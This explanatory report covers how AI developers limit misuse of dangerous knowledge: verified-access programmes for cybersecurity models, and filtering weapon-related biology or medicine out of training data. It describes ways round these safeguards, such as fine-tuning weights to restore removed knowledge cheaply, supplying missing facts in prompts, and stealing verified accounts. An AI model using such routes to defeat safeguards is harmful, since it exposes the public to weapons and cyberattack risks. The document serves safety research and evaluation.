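| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |

Google's similar programme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cybersecurity restrictions, according to Shao (2026), *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

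The checks get stricter with each level. For Defense Access, an individual shows Anthropic a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A company's own attack-testing team applying for Red Team Access must prove that the company has a security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews within two weeks, but heavy demand has slowed them. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

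Approval doesn't remove all limits. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and it can withdraw access at any time. OpenAI's looser safeguards apply only once an approved user turns them on. OpenAI also forbids customers from sharing their access with anyone else, because it would then no longer know who was using the model.

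Even approved users may have to wait for the most capable models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, at first only to a small group of Red customers. Shao reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. That is more than five times as many kernel flaws as in a July study with an earlier model. Criminals could use such attacks to take over servers.

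These results are evidence of how useful the model is to defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Neither the results nor this figure measures how much misuse the checks prevent. In its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't expect the checks to stop all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially when combined with its other safeguards.

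Both programmes are for cybersecurity, so neither helps a biologist whose questions trigger a classifier. A programme for biologists would need different evidence. A bank can authorise a test of its own computers, and an AI company can ask the bank to confirm this. Nobody owns a virus in the same way, so a biology programme would probably have to rely more on the applicant's institution and its oversight of dangerous research.

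### Objections

Applicants lose some privacy because they hand over identity documents and their work becomes easier to monitor. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, except organisations that already have an exemption. A security specialist's data may describe flaws nobody has fixed yet, which makes it worth stealing. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on systems they control, but independent researchers will probably have to trust the company with theirs.

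**Exclusion.** The people who run these checks make mistakes, and applicants may be unable to correct them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher who already belonged to Anthropic's programme describes passing the identity check but still being refused. OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't help. This is one person's account, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed access from some approved individuals because of a fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to apply again.

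The access rules exclude other people by design. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals can't apply for the highest level at either company. A small testing firm that lacks the usual accreditations can get Red Team Access from Anthropic only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs two certified testers. Such rules favour established firms in rich countries, though a talented beginner may be doing the same legitimate work. Wrongly rejecting a person is also a false positive, but it can block thousands of innocent prompts instead of one.

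**Stolen accounts.** A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because its safeguards are looser. Spam filters have a similar weakness, since mail from a hijacked company account passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. To make theft harder, OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a hardware security key since October 2026. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the key stores a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief can't get it with a fake login page. Anthropic makes members replace their API keys, the passwords their programs use, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December its Defense Access level will no longer allow long-lived keys. These measures do little against an approved employee who misuses the access or sells it.

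When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see the prompts or limit their number, and has no account to close. If such a model can do what GPT-6 Cyber does, an attacker has no reason to apply for access to GPT-6 Cyber or to steal an account that has it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) accepts that advanced attack capabilities will become widely available and calls the time until then a "defender's window", in which defenders can find and repair flaws first. On that view, verified access is worth having even if it only delays attackers, provided that defenders use the time. The argument works much less well for biology, because people can't repair weaknesses in the human body the way they repair flaws in software.

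## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

Classifiers and account checks restrict who can use a model's dangerous knowledge, but anyone who gets past them can still reach it. A developer can instead try to build a model that lacks the knowledge. This is especially useful for open-weight models, whose users can leave the filters out.

Microsoft made a similar choice about macros, small programs inside Office documents. Criminals emailed documents with harmful macros and persuaded recipients to turn them on with a single click, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What it Means*. In 2022 Microsoft began to remove the one-click option for files from the internet, so Office blocked their macros without having to judge which were harmful.

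Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that the use of macros in the email attacks it analysed fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using shortcut files or container files, such as compressed archives, rose by nearly 175 percent. Containers could get macros past the block because Windows marked the downloaded container as coming from the internet but not the document inside it.

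Many attackers moved before Microsoft's block was fully in place. Microsoft announced its plans in October 2021 and February 2022, and it paused and resumed the rollout as late as July, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Proofpoint's figures count campaigns, not infected computers, so they don't show how much harm the block prevented. Attackers had other ways to run a program on a victim's machine. Removing knowledge from a language model has a similar weakness if an attacker can easily put it back.

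### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted some of the models never to read about biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in for dangerous material, they used a public collection of research papers on related subjects, such as how viruses become more infectious.

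The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers. The researchers dropped those that were too common in general biology papers, which left a denylist of 6,178 terms. A program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the main training text, needed no further check. In the second stage, a classifier checked the remaining documents and removed those it flagged as suspicious. Building and running the filter added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

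In a test on scientific papers, the denylist flagged 98 percent of the papers on the unwanted subjects (its recall). Only 58 percent of the papers it flagged were on those subjects (its precision), and precision fell to 44 percent when the test included web pages.

The denylist's precision was probably much lower on the real training text, where dangerous documents are rarer. It flagged 8.4 percent of the main training text. When the researchers set the classifier to remove only documents it rated at least 50 percent likely to be dangerous, the two stages together removed 0.9 percent. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents the denylist flagged were harmless.

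O'Brien and colleagues tried the denylist alone and with the classifier. Training had a long main phase and a short final phase with more scientific text, and they could use a different filter in each. The table gives the share of test questions that the models answered correctly.

| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
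| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Denylist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Denylist alone, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on the biology tests, and the filtered models scored about that when they could not see the answer options. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps partly because the options can contain clues. On the original version of the multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. For the version used here, the researchers had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering hardly changed general ability, but even the unfiltered model was weak, so there was little dangerous knowledge for the filter to keep it from learning.

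### Why a word list was good enough

A denylist this imprecise would make a chatbot unbearable to use, but it worked on training text, partly because scientists use standard terms, undisguised, so that colleagues can find and understand their papers. The researchers also filtered a fixed collection, so nobody could see what the list blocked and then reword a document. Both conditions also help denylists work in other settings.

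A false positive also does much less harm here, because it removes one text from training rather than denying a chatbot user an answer. The denylist alone removed about 35 million of some 410 million documents in the main phase, and the model could learn most of the harmless facts in them from other documents. It probably still lost some harmless knowledge, since the denylist removed any document that contained both "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". The model's score on a broad exam of school and university subjects fell from 44.9 to 43.2 percent.

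False negatives also matter less as long as a model needs many documents to learn a subject, but larger models can learn more from each example. Somebody could also plant disguised text on the web, hoping a developer will train on it, and the filter would then face an adaptive attacker.

Developers have published little about their own filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful training text, but none explained exactly what it had removed or how it had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

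### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new text. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to defeat safeguards that a developer adds to a finished model, including unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge the model already has.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* on the kind of papers they had filtered out of the training data, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models were more than ten times as resistant to this fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one rival safeguard but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

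Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who has the right text can overcome that resistance with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, but argue that good training data may be the real obstacle. The collection they used, similar ones on other subjects and the test questions cost over $200,000 in total to make.

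Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences that are mostly available in public databases. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. The larger the model, the more this filtering reduced its performance on viral proteins, with almost no effect on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

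### Smaller pieces of text and removable parts

Filtering whole documents removes harmless text along with the dangerous parts, and it can miss a dangerous passage in a document about something else. A model can still learn from short passages like these. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned some basic French from short quotations in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried instead to remove medicine while keeping biology. A classifier marked medical tokens by their context, since a word such as "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In the most effective version, the researchers replaced each marked token with a blank.

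At 1.8 billion parameters, the resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing, compared with one 30th for document filtering. A model doesn't need to know a subject in detail to recognise that it should refuse questions about it. The model with blanks learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one, without refusing more questions on other subjects.

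Another approach lets the model learn the subject in a part that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of each layer of a model for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only that part. When the model trained on text that was clearly about something else, the researchers switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. Most other text could change either part. After training, they deleted the reserved part by setting it to zero.

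Labelling mistakes do less harm with this method, because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also tends to change the reserved part. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens taught the rest of the model only as much as 965,000 tokens would have in ordinary training. If a filter had missed them, they would have had their full effect. The biology version needed 5 to 6 percent more computing and was about as resistant to fine-tuning as a model trained with a strict document filter.

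In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues give each dangerous subject its own removable module. A company could then switch on the virology module for a vetted vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one such model could replace several separately filtered ones. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its products.

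Developers can also use the removed documents to make the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents before training. Every 50 steps during training, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. The table shows how much medical text models with about a billion parameters needed in fine-tuning before they predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

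| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

With suppression, fine-tuning took about 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, but the total of 2.09 million was still only about 0.01 percent of the tokens used to train the model. After longer attacks, the suppressed model answered medical questions about as well as the token-filtered one. These totals are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies used different subjects and different tests of success, so comparing them doesn't show which method is stronger.

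### Other ways to get the knowledge

A user can supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models each question with a summary of a research paper containing the answer. The filtered models did well. An added safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of such material reduced their scores, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the summaries.

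The researchers point out that someone who can find the text with a search tool could read it without the model. That is reassuring when the danger lies in a single fact, but a beginner may need the model's help to understand and combine many papers. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can use a classifier to check for dangerous material in the text users paste in and in the model's reasoning about it.

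Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. A vaccine researcher needs to know how viruses spread, and a filter can't remove that knowledge for attackers while keeping it for researchers. Switchable modules help only if the developer can tell researchers from attackers. For crimes such as fraud, there may be no separate knowledge to remove, because writing a convincing false invoice takes the same skills as writing a real one.

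Censors can use these methods too. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that keyword filters can remove particular historical events from training text. A chatbot trained without any account of the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 could not describe them unless somebody supplied the information, so its developer would have less need for an output filter.

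A capable model may also work out what the developer removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 percent of the gap between it and the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests, and 33 percent on another. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained only on pictures that a safety filter had passed still produced unsafe images, 16.6 percent of the time in one set-up. That result may have little bearing on weapons, because a model can make an unsafe picture by combining harmless elements, while a working weapon depends on exact facts.

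Roland and colleagues reply that a model trained without virology would at least have to use computing power to derive it, and that a company could watch for this on its own servers. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful for similar reasons, but they warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses. The largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and could answer fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions even without a filter, so the experiments can't show how much a leading model could work out from ordinary textbooks.
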